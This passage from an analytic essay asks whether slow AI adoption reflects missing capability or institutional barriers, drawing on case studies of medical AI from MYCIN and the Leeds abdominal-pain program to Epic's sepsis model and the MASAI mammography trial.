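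Patel did name one missing ability in advance, continual learning, but his prediction about it has done badly. He expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course for combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of more than $200 billion by the end of the year. As far as he could tell, developers had made no progress on continual learning at all. The year-end figure was a projection, but it is much sooner than Patel expected, and without the ability he thought was holding the models back.

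The surge still supports his broader claim that capability limits use. Wiblin traces the surge to Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers adopted in December 2025. Scaling and further training had made the model less likely to go wrong at each step, until handing over a well-specified task was quicker than doing it oneself. Companies had much the same lawyers and security rules in January as in November. Shapiro had expected the next three to five years to be mostly about integration, but within months better models had changed how programmers worked. This is strong evidence about programming, which had few barriers to begin with, but weaker evidence about other fields.

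AI still lacks some of the abilities that whole jobs require. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put an AI manager in charge of a café in Stockholm. The manager had the authority to act, and outsiders would deal with it. It hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband. But it also sometimes forgot to order the day's food, and it invented a floor plan for its outdoor seating application, both of which are failures of ability. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, though this is weak evidence because many cafés run by people fail too. On AA-Briefcase, a new test built from month-long office projects, Wiblin reports that the leading model completed everything required in only about 3% of tasks.

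## The case that the two causes cannot be fully separated, and the tests that remain

It may not be possible to measure the effects of institutions and missing ability separately, which we would need to do to say which matters more. Systems improve through use, so a barrier to use can also stop a system from becoming good enough. Removing the barriers may also achieve little until the system improves, and vice versa.

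### How a barrier to use becomes a limit on ability

In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says "adoption puts a speed limit on innovation". He thinks AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing real work.

A limit on deployment could cause a capability stall by keeping a system from meeting rare situations often enough to learn them. Suppose a situation comes up on one trip in 10,000, and driverless cars must meet it 100 times before they handle it well. The developer then needs about a million trips. A fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day would complete them in 100 days, but a pilot scheme that the regulator limits to 100 trips a day would take about 27 years. After five years, the pilot's cars would have met the situation only about 18 times. An engineer who tested them on it would correctly report a capability stall, even though the limit on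 trips had caused it.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan debated how far this limit holds. Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, said delays arise because developers have to wait for real-world data and because people may not want to be guinea pigs while developers fix a system's bugs. Narayanan agreed, and added that developers won't always have to write special code for unusual cases. A system can learn to handle them, but often only inside real organisations.

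Cotra objects that learning may transfer from settings where practice is easy to get, such as games, programming and simulations. She suggested that ten million runs on video games might reduce the real-world examples a model needs to become a lawyer from ten million to 10,000. A similar improvement would make the pilot scheme's limit almost harmless. If a car needed to meet the rare situation once instead of 100 times, it would do so in about 100 days at 100 trips a day.

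Narayanan accepted that strong transfer would count against his view. He said the most convincing evidence would be a real-world skill developed mostly in a lab, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. A reliable shopping agent that was too slow and expensive to sell would also persuade him, because he didn't expect cost to remain an obstacle for long. But as of April 2025 he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone could make agents reliable.

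They also disagreed about why models are unreliable. Narayanan measures reliability separately from capability and expects it to improve slowly, though he said improvement need not be slow. Cotra thinks models lack one or two abilities, especially noticing their own mistakes and learning from little data. A model that matched people at these might become reliable without huge amounts of practice in each field. Restricting use today could delay capable systems by years if Narayanan is right, but does little to delay them if Cotra is.

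The harm that errors can do makes the two causes even harder to separate in medicine and driving. Narayanan found AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop on the web, partly because a poor report does less harm than a wrong purchase. People allow a system less practice where its mistakes can kill, and they also write more rules for it, so it is likely to be both less able and more restricted.

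*The Goodhart Singularity* (Tom Reed, 2026), which Reed admits makes bombastic claims, takes learning through use much further. He argues that for most tasks, the data a model needs for practice do not exist until somebody deploys it. For example, the internet is full of advice on negotiation but has few step-by-step records of successful negotiations. Programming is an exception because the code is itself the work. Reed compares training on text about other tasks to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games.

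Reed answers three objections. Learning more from each example doesn't help, he argues, if there are no examples. Simulations don't solve the problem either, because a developer can't score a simulated task without knowing what success looks like, and customers reveal much of what they want only by choosing. He notes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the answers that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. A model might instead learn on the job as people do, but Reed replies that developers would need a varied set of real problems to tell which learning method was best.

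This last reply is the least convincing, because it shows that such a method would be hard to test, not that it would be impossible to build. Reed is also arguing against the idea that AI research inside a data centre could quickly produce superintelligence, and narrower systems may need much less. For example, a company can train scan-reading software on a hospital's archive, where later records show which patients had the disease, without using it on any new patients.

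A barrier to deployment also limits ability only if it stops use that the system learns from. In Illinois, professionals must review AI treatment plans, but each correction they make could still teach the developer something. Kodiak's trucks gained experience with an observer aboard. Once a person steps in, nobody sees what the machine would have done next, but a rule that requires supervision should still slow learning much less than a ban.

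### Why "what share is regulation?" may have no answer

In an invented example, clinics now use an AI system in 2% of the cases it was designed for. The table shows the share of cases in which they would use it if the government lifted its rules, if the developer improved the system, or both.

| | Rules stay | Rules lifted |
|---|---|---|
| System stays the same | 2% | 5% |
| System improves | 6% | 60% |

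Lifting the rules adds only 3 points, because few clinics want a system that makes so many mistakes. Improving the system adds only 4, because the rules still keep most clinics from using it. Doing both adds 58 points, 51 more than the two separate gains combined.

Regulation's share therefore depends on which change is counted first. If the government lifts the rules first, regulation accounts for 3 of the 58 points, or 5%. If the developer improves the system first, lifting the rules then adds 54 points, or 93%. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result, averages the two orders and gives regulation 49%. But it splits the 51 points equally by convention, not because of any evidence from the clinics.

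Such interactions are likely wherever a system must meet several conditions at once. The Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes a similar effect within a single job. Automating one task changes the return to automating another, so firms may adopt several tools together.

The causes need not interact, however. If lifting the rules alone raised use from 2% to 40%, improving the system alone raised it to 6%, and doing both raised it to 44%, regulation would account for 38 of the 42 points whichever change came first. Even in the first example, some useful questions have clear answers. A health minister considering repeal should expect a gain of 3 points this year, and a forecaster estimating the effect of a better system under present law should expect 4. But a 3-point rise after repeal would not show that the rules will never matter much.

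### Five tests and their confounds

Five kinds of evidence can still help tell capability stalls from deployment stalls, but each has a confound, something else that could produce the same result. The most common confound is that regulators, insurers and customers respond to performance, so a system often gets more freedom because it has improved.

One test compares how much the same system is used under different rules, either in two places or in one place before and after a rule change. If use is much higher under the looser rules, the stricter ones were probably holding it back. But regulators may have written the stricter rules because the system performed badly. California banned Waymo from freeways for this reason, so the fall in freeway trips reflects the driving as well as the ban. A rule change is better evidence if it has little to do with how well the system does the task. The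 warning-triangle exemption for driverless trucks was closer to this, since it concerned how to mark a stopped truck.

One test is whether the developer holds back where the law allows use, since it usually knows more about its system's failures than outsiders do. If a company is allowed to run driverless cars in heavy rain but keeps them parked, it probably doubts that they can cope. But a company with a good system may also hold back because it fears lawsuits, or fears that one crash will lead to stricter rules everywhere. Where the company holds back can help to separate these motives. If it doubts its system, it should avoid difficult conditions, while if it fears lawsuits, it should avoid places where courts award large damages, even if the roads there are easy.

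**The same task in an unregulated setting.** One test is whether a machine can do the task where few rules apply. A warehouse owner, for example, generally needs no licence to try a robot that packs boxes. Failure in such a setting is much more informative than success, because the unregulated version of a task is often easier. A machine that cannot do the easier version, even when nobody forbids it, has a capability stall. If machines do the task well there but nobody uses them where many rules apply, regulation may be the obstacle, but the regulated task may also be too hard for them. A truck on a private road may never meet a cyclist, so its success there is weak evidence that it could drive on a city street.

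One test is whether use rises when someone starts paying for it. Suppose an insurer starts paying clinics for scans that a machine reads, and use rises sharply. Lack of payment was probably a barrier. But insurers may wait for evidence that a system works before they pay, so better performance could explain both the payment and the rise. Payment can also increase the use of a bad system, so the rise doesn't show that the machine reads scans well. If use stays flat, another obstacle remains, which could be poor accuracy, liability or the trouble of changing the clinic's routine.

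One test is whether human helpers remain when no rule requires them. Firms have a strong incentive to stop paying people they don't need, so if a company keeps a safety observer in each vehicle when no law requires it, the vehicle probably still needs one. But the observer may instead be there to reassure passengers, satisfy an insurer or collect training data. A company can also move its helpers to a distant office, which makes the vehicle look more independent than it is. The number of helpers per machine and how often they step in are therefore better evidence than whether anyone is on board.

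The tests are more persuasive together because they have different confounds. Fear of lawsuits might explain why a company keeps its cars off the freeway, but not why its robots drop boxes in its own warehouse. Even together, though, the tests apply only to the present system. In the clinic example, repeal would have little effect now but a large effect once the system improved.

### Anthropic's comparison of theoretical and observed exposure

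Researchers can compare what AI might do with what people use it for across the whole economy, instead of testing one system at a time. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) did this for Anthropic in *Labor market impacts of AI* and concluded that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability. In computing and mathematics jobs, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. The 61-point gap does not establish a capability overhang, because neither number measures what is needed to show that AI can already do the work it isn't being used for.

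The theoretical figure comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). They asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for a task without lowering the quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. The extra software did not have to exist, as long as somebody could develop it.

Observed exposure adds records of how people use Claude. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, give the formula for each task:

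observed exposure = U × F × α

U is 1 if the task appears at least 100 times in work-related Claude data, and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if the 2023 theoretical score is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. α ranges from 0.5, when Claude only assists a person, to 1, when it does the task automatically. Massenkoff and McCrory then average the task scores in each job, weighted by the time workers spend on each task. Computer programmers scored highest, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, were in jobs that scored zero.

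Theoretical exposure does not show that a model can do a task, because nobody tested a model on the tasks. People and GPT-4 read short task descriptions and judged whether a model could help save time, which is much easier than doing the task unaided to a human standard. The human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that good ratings would need people who know the jobs.

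One of the tasks with a full score is authorising drug refills and giving pharmacies prescription information. Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen Claude do this, but they agree that a language model could speed it up. A model might well halve the time by drafting the message to the pharmacy, but that wouldn't show that it could safely decide whether the patient should have the drug. They give the example while explaining why use may fall short, and their reasons include the models' limitations as well as legal constraints, software requirements and human checks.

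Much of the theoretical figure depends on software that did not exist when the raters scored the tasks. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that a language model alone could greatly speed up about 15% of tasks, and that added software would raise this to between 47% and 56%. If nobody has built the software, no available system can do the task, so this part of the gap is a capability stall. The results also depend heavily on how much credit the unbuilt software is given. Using the 2023 scores, Mouchel and colleagues found 5.5 million American workers in jobs with exposure above 0.5 with no credit for such software, 36.2 million with the usual half credit and 74.1 million with full credit.

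Seven newer models also rated the tasks again, using news reports, research and information about each workplace. In the version adjusted to match Claude use, the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, while the score for general paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05. These are still models' judgements, unchecked by people who do the jobs, but the changes show how unstable the theoretical scores are.

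The 2023 ratings can be too low as well as too high. Raters imagined a model that could take in only 2,000 words at a time and knew no recent facts, so newer systems may do things the raters ruled out. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) criticizes policy analysts for continuing to use the old ratings without the later improvements in method.

Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match had an observed exposure score above zero. A zero may mean that AI cannot help, that firms have been slow to adopt it, that workers use another company's product, or that the task is too rare to reach 100 observations. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, warned that usage can severely understate what AI can do where organisations adopt it slowly.

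The two measures also overlap. The factor F gives a task a score of zero if the 2023 raters thought AI could not help with it, however often people use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) therefore rejects such hybrid scores as independent evidence of adoption. The overlap probably has little effect on the overall gap, because only 3% of Claude use fell on tasks that the raters had ruled out. The weight for assistance matters more, because a job in which people used Claude for every task, but always as an assistant, would score only 50%. An observed exposure of 33% could therefore mean that people use Claude in tasks that fill between 33% and 66% of their working time.

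The computing figures suggest that professional regulation cannot explain most of the gap in programming, because programmers need no licence. Poor reliability, slow changes in working habits, use of rival products and the half weight for assistance are more plausible explanations. The usage data come from August and November 2025, just before the surge in AI programming that Wiblin describes, so the gap has probably narrowed since.

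Outside computing, the two causes are harder to separate. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, found the lowest adoption in personal services and in tasks that require manual work or direct contact with people or equipment. Some of this work involves care or safety, and they think responsibility or liability may limit use there. A chatbot can't lift a patient, and even if it could, a hospital might not trust it with the patient's care, so either explanation would predict low use in such jobs.

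## Does matching doctors on a test show that a system can do the job?

People who say medicine is in a deployment stall usually point to a test in which software did as well as doctors. Those who blame missing capability reply that the test was easier than the job, so we should expect low use. Several studies have followed medical systems from good test results into more realistic use, and most found that performance fell. The remedy depends on whether it fell because the model was weak or because of conditions in the clinic, such as poor lighting.

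### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, and this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. A Google system could grade a photograph in under ten minutes with more than 90% accuracy. It had also done well against human graders in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019), but all 25,326 photographs in that study were clear enough to grade.

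Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed the system in 11 Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject unclear ones, because a guess might be wrong. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a later review in Retinal Physician, puts the share of rejected images at 8% to 39%.

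A patient whose photograph failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. The internet connection caused further delay. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

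If the system accepted 80% of the images and was right about 90% of those, it gave a correct answer for only about 72% of all images. Its accuracy on a test of clear photographs alone would still be 90%.

The problems came mostly from the inputs and the setting. The rejected photographs were a capability stall, since a person still had to examine those patients. But better lamps and cameras would probably have made many of the images usable, and a faster connection would have shortened the queue. A clinic that knows this but can't afford the equipment is in a deployment stall.

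The system also did well in a test under these conditions. Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, used it to screen 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. A regional retina specialist checked every image as a precaution, and a panel of specialists decided the correct answer. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the regional specialists caught 84.8%. It correctly cleared 95.4% of patients without such disease, and the specialists cleared 95.5%.

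Beede and her colleagues did their fieldwork during a prospective study of the system's accuracy, very likely the one by Ruamviboonsuk's team. A system can therefore match specialists and still make a clinic run worse. Ruamviboonsuk's team referred patients whose images were unreadable, which is safe but takes up specialists' time. In all, the system referred 31.5% of patients, for eye disease, poor vision or an unreadable image.

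### The outside checks of Epic's sepsis model

Epic's sepsis tool failed for a simpler reason: the model was poor. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it against the records of 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. It missed two thirds of sepsis cases, or 1,709 out of 2,552 stays, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Yet it raised alerts on 18% of all patients. Only about 12% of alerts were correct, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*.

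A common measure for such models is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher risk score than one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. The model flagged sepsis that a clinician had missed in only 7% of the patients with sepsis, according to figures in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

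Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition relied on billing codes. These codes record what the hospital treated and charged for, so using antibiotics as an input could help the model predict the codes without giving staff any warning. Epic tested its model against the wrong labels, so a good score was little evidence that it could do the job.

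Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one at the same health systems. Hospitals got this improvement without a change in the law, which supports calling the earlier problem a capability stall.

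The new model still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. The 60% also overstates how many cases the model catches. The model cannot give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as missed lowers the share caught to about 42%. A nurse may find such a tool useful as a prompt, but no hospital could let it decide alone who has sepsis. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives.

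### Chatbots that knew the answer and users who didn't get it

Language models now do very well in medical exams. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary people could use that knowledge. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, each about a person who falls ill at home, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches.

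The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model reads the full scenario alone | 95% |
| Model talks to a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant gives a final answer | Less than 34.5% |

The control group did better than the people with chatbots, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

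In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important facts. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, but only about a third were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

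Doctors have to deal with the same people, so the result can't be blamed on the users. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so part of a doctor's job is to ask. An exam question that supplies all the relevant facts doesn't test this skill. The participants had free access to the models and no rule restricted their use, yet they gained nothing, so this is a capability stall for the job of advising the public.

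Even when the models read the whole scenario themselves, with no user involved, they chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time. Participants with a chatbot did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. A patient mainly needs to know whether to go to hospital, and on that question the models alone did much worse than the doctors.

Tests without human participants would have missed most of this. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models told to act as patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and did poorly on different scenarios.

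The study has two main limits. The participants were not ill, and people paid £2.25 to read about invented symptoms may take less care than real patients. The models also date from 2024 and have since been replaced by much stronger ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on exams but think it unclear whether users would benefit. Developers are working on how models interview patients. Google Research is testing AMIE, a system that could take a patient's history before an appointment, with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A model that learned to ask what a doctor would ask might avoid much of the loss in the first half of the conversation.

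### Why a doctor with AI can do worse than the AI alone

Having a trained user may not solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone. In another study they cite, doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and the model alone did better than both groups.

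Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues looked for the reason in a 2023 experiment with professional radiologists, *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence*. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), they found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own opinion and ignored the overlap between what they knew and what the AI knew.

To illustrate the first error, suppose that an AI reads 90% of scans correctly, a doctor reads 80% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 scans, both will be right on 72 and both wrong on two. Only the AI will be right on 18, and only the doctor on eight. A doctor who follows the AI in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, will get 72 + 9 + 4 = 85 scans right. That is more than the 80 the doctor would get right working alone, but fewer than the AI's 90.

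A doctor working with an AI can beat the AI alone only if the doctor knows when to overrule it. Suppose they disagree on 26 scans, and the AI is right on 18 of them and wrong on eight. A doctor who follows the AI on 15 of the 18 and overrules it on six of the eight gets 93 scans right overall. This is difficult because, to the doctor, every disagreement looks like a mistake by the AI.

The second error is to treat agreement between the doctor and the AI as independent confirmation. Suppose that half of patients have the disease, and that the doctor and the AI both say a patient has it. If their evidence is independent, the doctor's odds of 4 to 1 and the AI's odds of 9 to 1 multiply to 36 to 1, or a 97% chance that they are right. But they are looking at the same picture, and the same shadow may have misled both. If the doctor saw only things that the AI had already taken into account, the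 doctor's opinion adds nothing and the probability stays at 90%. A doctor who ignores this overlap will think the chance of a mistake is 3% when it is 10%, and may skip a follow-up test that the patient needs.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* reports another experiment in which people also stuck too closely to their first assessment, although the AI was often more accurate than they were.

The fault here lies with the user, and this time it may produce a deployment stall. If a machine is better alone, a law that gives a clinician the final decision makes care worse as well as slower. But "better alone" in these studies means better on a set of test cases. A doctor's habit of overruling the machine lowers accuracy on ordinary cases, but it might save a patient whose case is unlike any in the test. The studies do not show how often that happens in a hospital. A hospital can also divide the work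 between the doctor and the machine, so that they don't both have to judge every case.

### A mammography trial that tested the whole process

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's breast screening programme. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

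*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the trial's final results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the usual two readers. Its main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This measure is demanding because it can reveal cancers that the radiologists and the AI all missed, and that a panel reviewing only the same images could also miss.

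There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 cancers in total. AusDoc reported this in its headline as a 12% cut, which is more than the trial can support. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be a large fall, no change or a modest rise. The result narrowly met the standard the researchers had set in advance for calling the AI no worse, which was to rule out a rise of 20% or more.

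Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers in its group, against 73.8% for the usual method, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that an earlier analysis found 29% more cancers with AI. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, and finding those would raise the detection figures without helping anyone. The trial's results so far can't show how many of these harmless cancers there were, or whether fewer women will die.

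The AI also cut the number of readings by 44%. With two readers per mammogram, screening 100 women takes 200 readings. If the AI sends ten of the mammograms to two readers and the rest to one, the total falls to 110, a drop of 45%. Almost all of the saving comes from dropping the second human reader, so it would be much smaller in a country where one radiologist already reads each mammogram.

A radiologist still looked at every image in MASAI, so the trial supports the claim that AI can safely replace most second readings in a programme like Sweden's, but does not show that AI could read mammograms alone. If a similar programme still uses two readers for every woman, the reason is now unlikely to be that the technology can't do this part of the work. But the final results came out only in January 2026, so a health service that had waited for them was waiting for proof of safety.

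### What a test has to include

A claim that a system has met the human standard for a job needs a test with at least these features:

- **Every patient who would turn up.** The test has to count unreadable photographs, and patients who fall ill before the blood results arrive, as part of the result.
- **The people and equipment that will be there.** That means nurses in a hurry, slow connections and patients who leave things out.
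- **The same division of labour.** A trial of AI with a radiologist cannot show what the AI would do alone, and a test of AI alone cannot show how well a radiologist would use it.
- **An independent answer key.** Billing codes are a poor one, while cancers that appear later are a good one.
- **A comparison with current practice.** Doctors make mistakes too, and the Thai system's 91.4% looks much better next to the specialists' 84.8%.

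The test also needs to cover several sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of Epic's first sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. Someone who saw only the highest score would have thought the model was fine.

Follow-up must also be long enough. *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* describes a test of Google's mammography system in clinics. The system found more cancers than the first human reader, but the researchers checked after only three months whether each patient had cancer, which is too soon to find most interval cancers.

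Few systems have met all of these conditions, but some now come close. MASAI meets them for its assistive role, except that it took place in one country's programme. The 2022 Thai study meets most of them for eye screening, although it judged the system against a panel of specialists and left out patients whose eyes nobody could photograph. Other eye-screening systems have also done well outside the laboratory. Retinal Physician's review describes a trial of one with 900 primary care patients, and a test of another, EyeArt, on 30,000 consecutive patients at three British screening centres. Because the patients were consecutive, the researchers could not choose the easy cases. For eye screening, at least, it is hard to attribute low use to a lack of evidence beyond exams.

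## Medical systems that met the human standard and were little used

Since the 1970s, several medical computer programs have matched doctors in a test and then gone almost unused. The oldest predate modern chatbots and the recent state laws on AI. A program like this is good evidence of a deployment stall if it matched doctors at the job a hospital needed done, but some matched them only at a smaller task.

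### MYCIN's prescriptions for meningitis

MYCIN was a Stanford University program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Its builders drew its rules from the experience of infectious-disease specialists and added information from published cases and the records of three hospitals. An early test on blood infections went well, but the result was hard to interpret because the test wasn't blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment.

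*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a blinded test on meningitis, an infection that doctors often have to treat before they know which organism is causing it. A doctor who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases from hospital records. MYCIN received a written summary of each patient's history, examination and test results up to the start of treatment. Five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a more junior specialist, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries. They could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. The test also included the treatment each patient had actually received.

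Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all ten prescriptions for each case, without knowing that one came from a computer. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it was equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases where most evaluators accepted the treatment | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
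| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment the patient received | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but its lead of two ratings out of 80 is too small to show that it was better than the best specialist. The safer conclusion is that it matched the specialists. There was a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, which is unsurprising because one of them was a student. MYCIN also used drugs sparingly. The doctors who treated the patients had covered every organism, but in eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those a single drug or none would have been enough.

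Ten cases is a small sample, although MYCIN also did well in less formal tests on several hundred others. A more serious limit is that it started from a summary somebody else had written, while a specialist called to a bedside has to examine the patient and decide which facts matter. The Stanford doctors didn't have to do this in the test either, so the comparison was fair but covered only part of their job.

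Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine care. Its developers, Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976), had written that it ran only in a research setting and needed more evaluation before clinics used it. After the blinded test, Yu and colleagues still wanted trials in a clinical environment. They left open whether doctors would accept the program, whether it would benefit patients, what it would cost and what the legal position would be.

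The best-supported explanation for why MYCIN was little used is that it didn't fit the way doctors and hospitals worked. A doctor had to answer a long series of questions at a computer terminal, at a time when hospitals kept their records on paper. People also blame fear of lawsuits, but MYCIN never got far enough into practice for a court or regulator to stop it.

Upkeep would have been another obstacle. MYCIN's advice was sometimes more up to date than the textbooks because specialists kept revising its rules. A hospital that relied on it would have needed someone to keep revising them, and the program would still have covered only two kinds of infection. MYCIN was therefore in a deployment stall as a prescriber for meningitis, but no program of the time could have replaced an infectious-disease specialist.

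### The abdominal-pain program in Leeds

The surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds, England, built a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. The diagnosis matters because appendicitis usually needs an operation, while many other pains go away by themselves. The program used Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability given new evidence. It started with how common each disease was among such patients, then adjusted the probability of each disease based on the patient's symptoms.

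In a simplified example with invented numbers, a quarter of patients have appendicitis and the rest have pain that will settle. The starting odds of appendicitis are 1 to 3. Suppose the pain has moved to the lower right abdomen in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 15% of the others. That symptom is four times as common with appendicitis, so it raises the odds to 4 to 3, a probability of 57%. If the patient also has a second symptom that is three times as common with appendicitis, the odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. This calculation treats the symptoms as independent once the disease is known, which is only roughly true.

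In the team's 1972 comparison, the program's diagnoses were right more often than those of the hospital's senior doctors. This test was closer to real work than MYCIN's because the patients were arriving at the hospital in pain, and an operation or the later course of the illness could show who had been right. In a later trial in several British hospitals, reported in 1986, doctors diagnosed patients more accurately and performed unnecessary operations less often after the program was introduced.

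The computer's calculations may not account for all of that improvement. To use the program, doctors had to fill in a standard form for every patient, which made them ask questions they might otherwise have skipped. They also learned how often their diagnoses had been right. A hospital could have used the form and the feedback without buying a computer. The trial is good evidence that the form, feedback and program together helped, but weaker evidence about the value of the calculations.

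The program still didn't become a normal part of emergency care. The reasons are less certain than the results, but filling in the form took time that a busy junior doctor might not have. The program also depended on local figures. If the pain moves to the lower right in 30% of another city's harmless cases, the symptom only doubles the odds of appendicitis. A program that still multiplies them by four will recommend too many operations. Collecting new figures for each region would have been slow and expensive. Ultrasound and CT scans later let doctors look for an inflamed appendix directly, which removed much of the need to calculate.

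The Leeds system is a stronger case than MYCIN for the view that institutions are what mainly limits deployment, because hospitals had evidence from real patients and no law prevented its use. But the obstacles were the need for staff time and local data, so changing the law would have done little to increase its use.

### Sedasys

Sedasys was a Johnson & Johnson machine that gave healthy adults the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and similar examinations. It monitored the patient's breathing and oxygen level, and repeatedly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset. If the patient stopped responding or the oxygen level fell, the machine reduced or stopped the drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2013, and the company withdrew it in 2016 after poor sales.

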